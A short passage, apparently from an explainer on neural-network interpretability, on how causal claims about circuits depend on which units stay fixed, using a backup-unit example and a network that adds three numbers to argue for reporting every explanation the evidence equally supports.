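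The difficulty is deciding which counterfactual a trail stands for. Joshi and colleagues say that such a claim has to specify what stays fixed. In the example with the backup unit r, the output without a would have been 0.7 if r is allowed to respond, but 0 if r is held fixed. Someone who says that the tumour-boundary concept caused a diagnosis also has to say what replaces that concept.

When several graphs pass the same tests, Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the whole class of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For the network that adds three numbers, swaps of two units at a time would support the claim that the output depends on the sum of x, y and z, but not a claim about which pair the network adds first.
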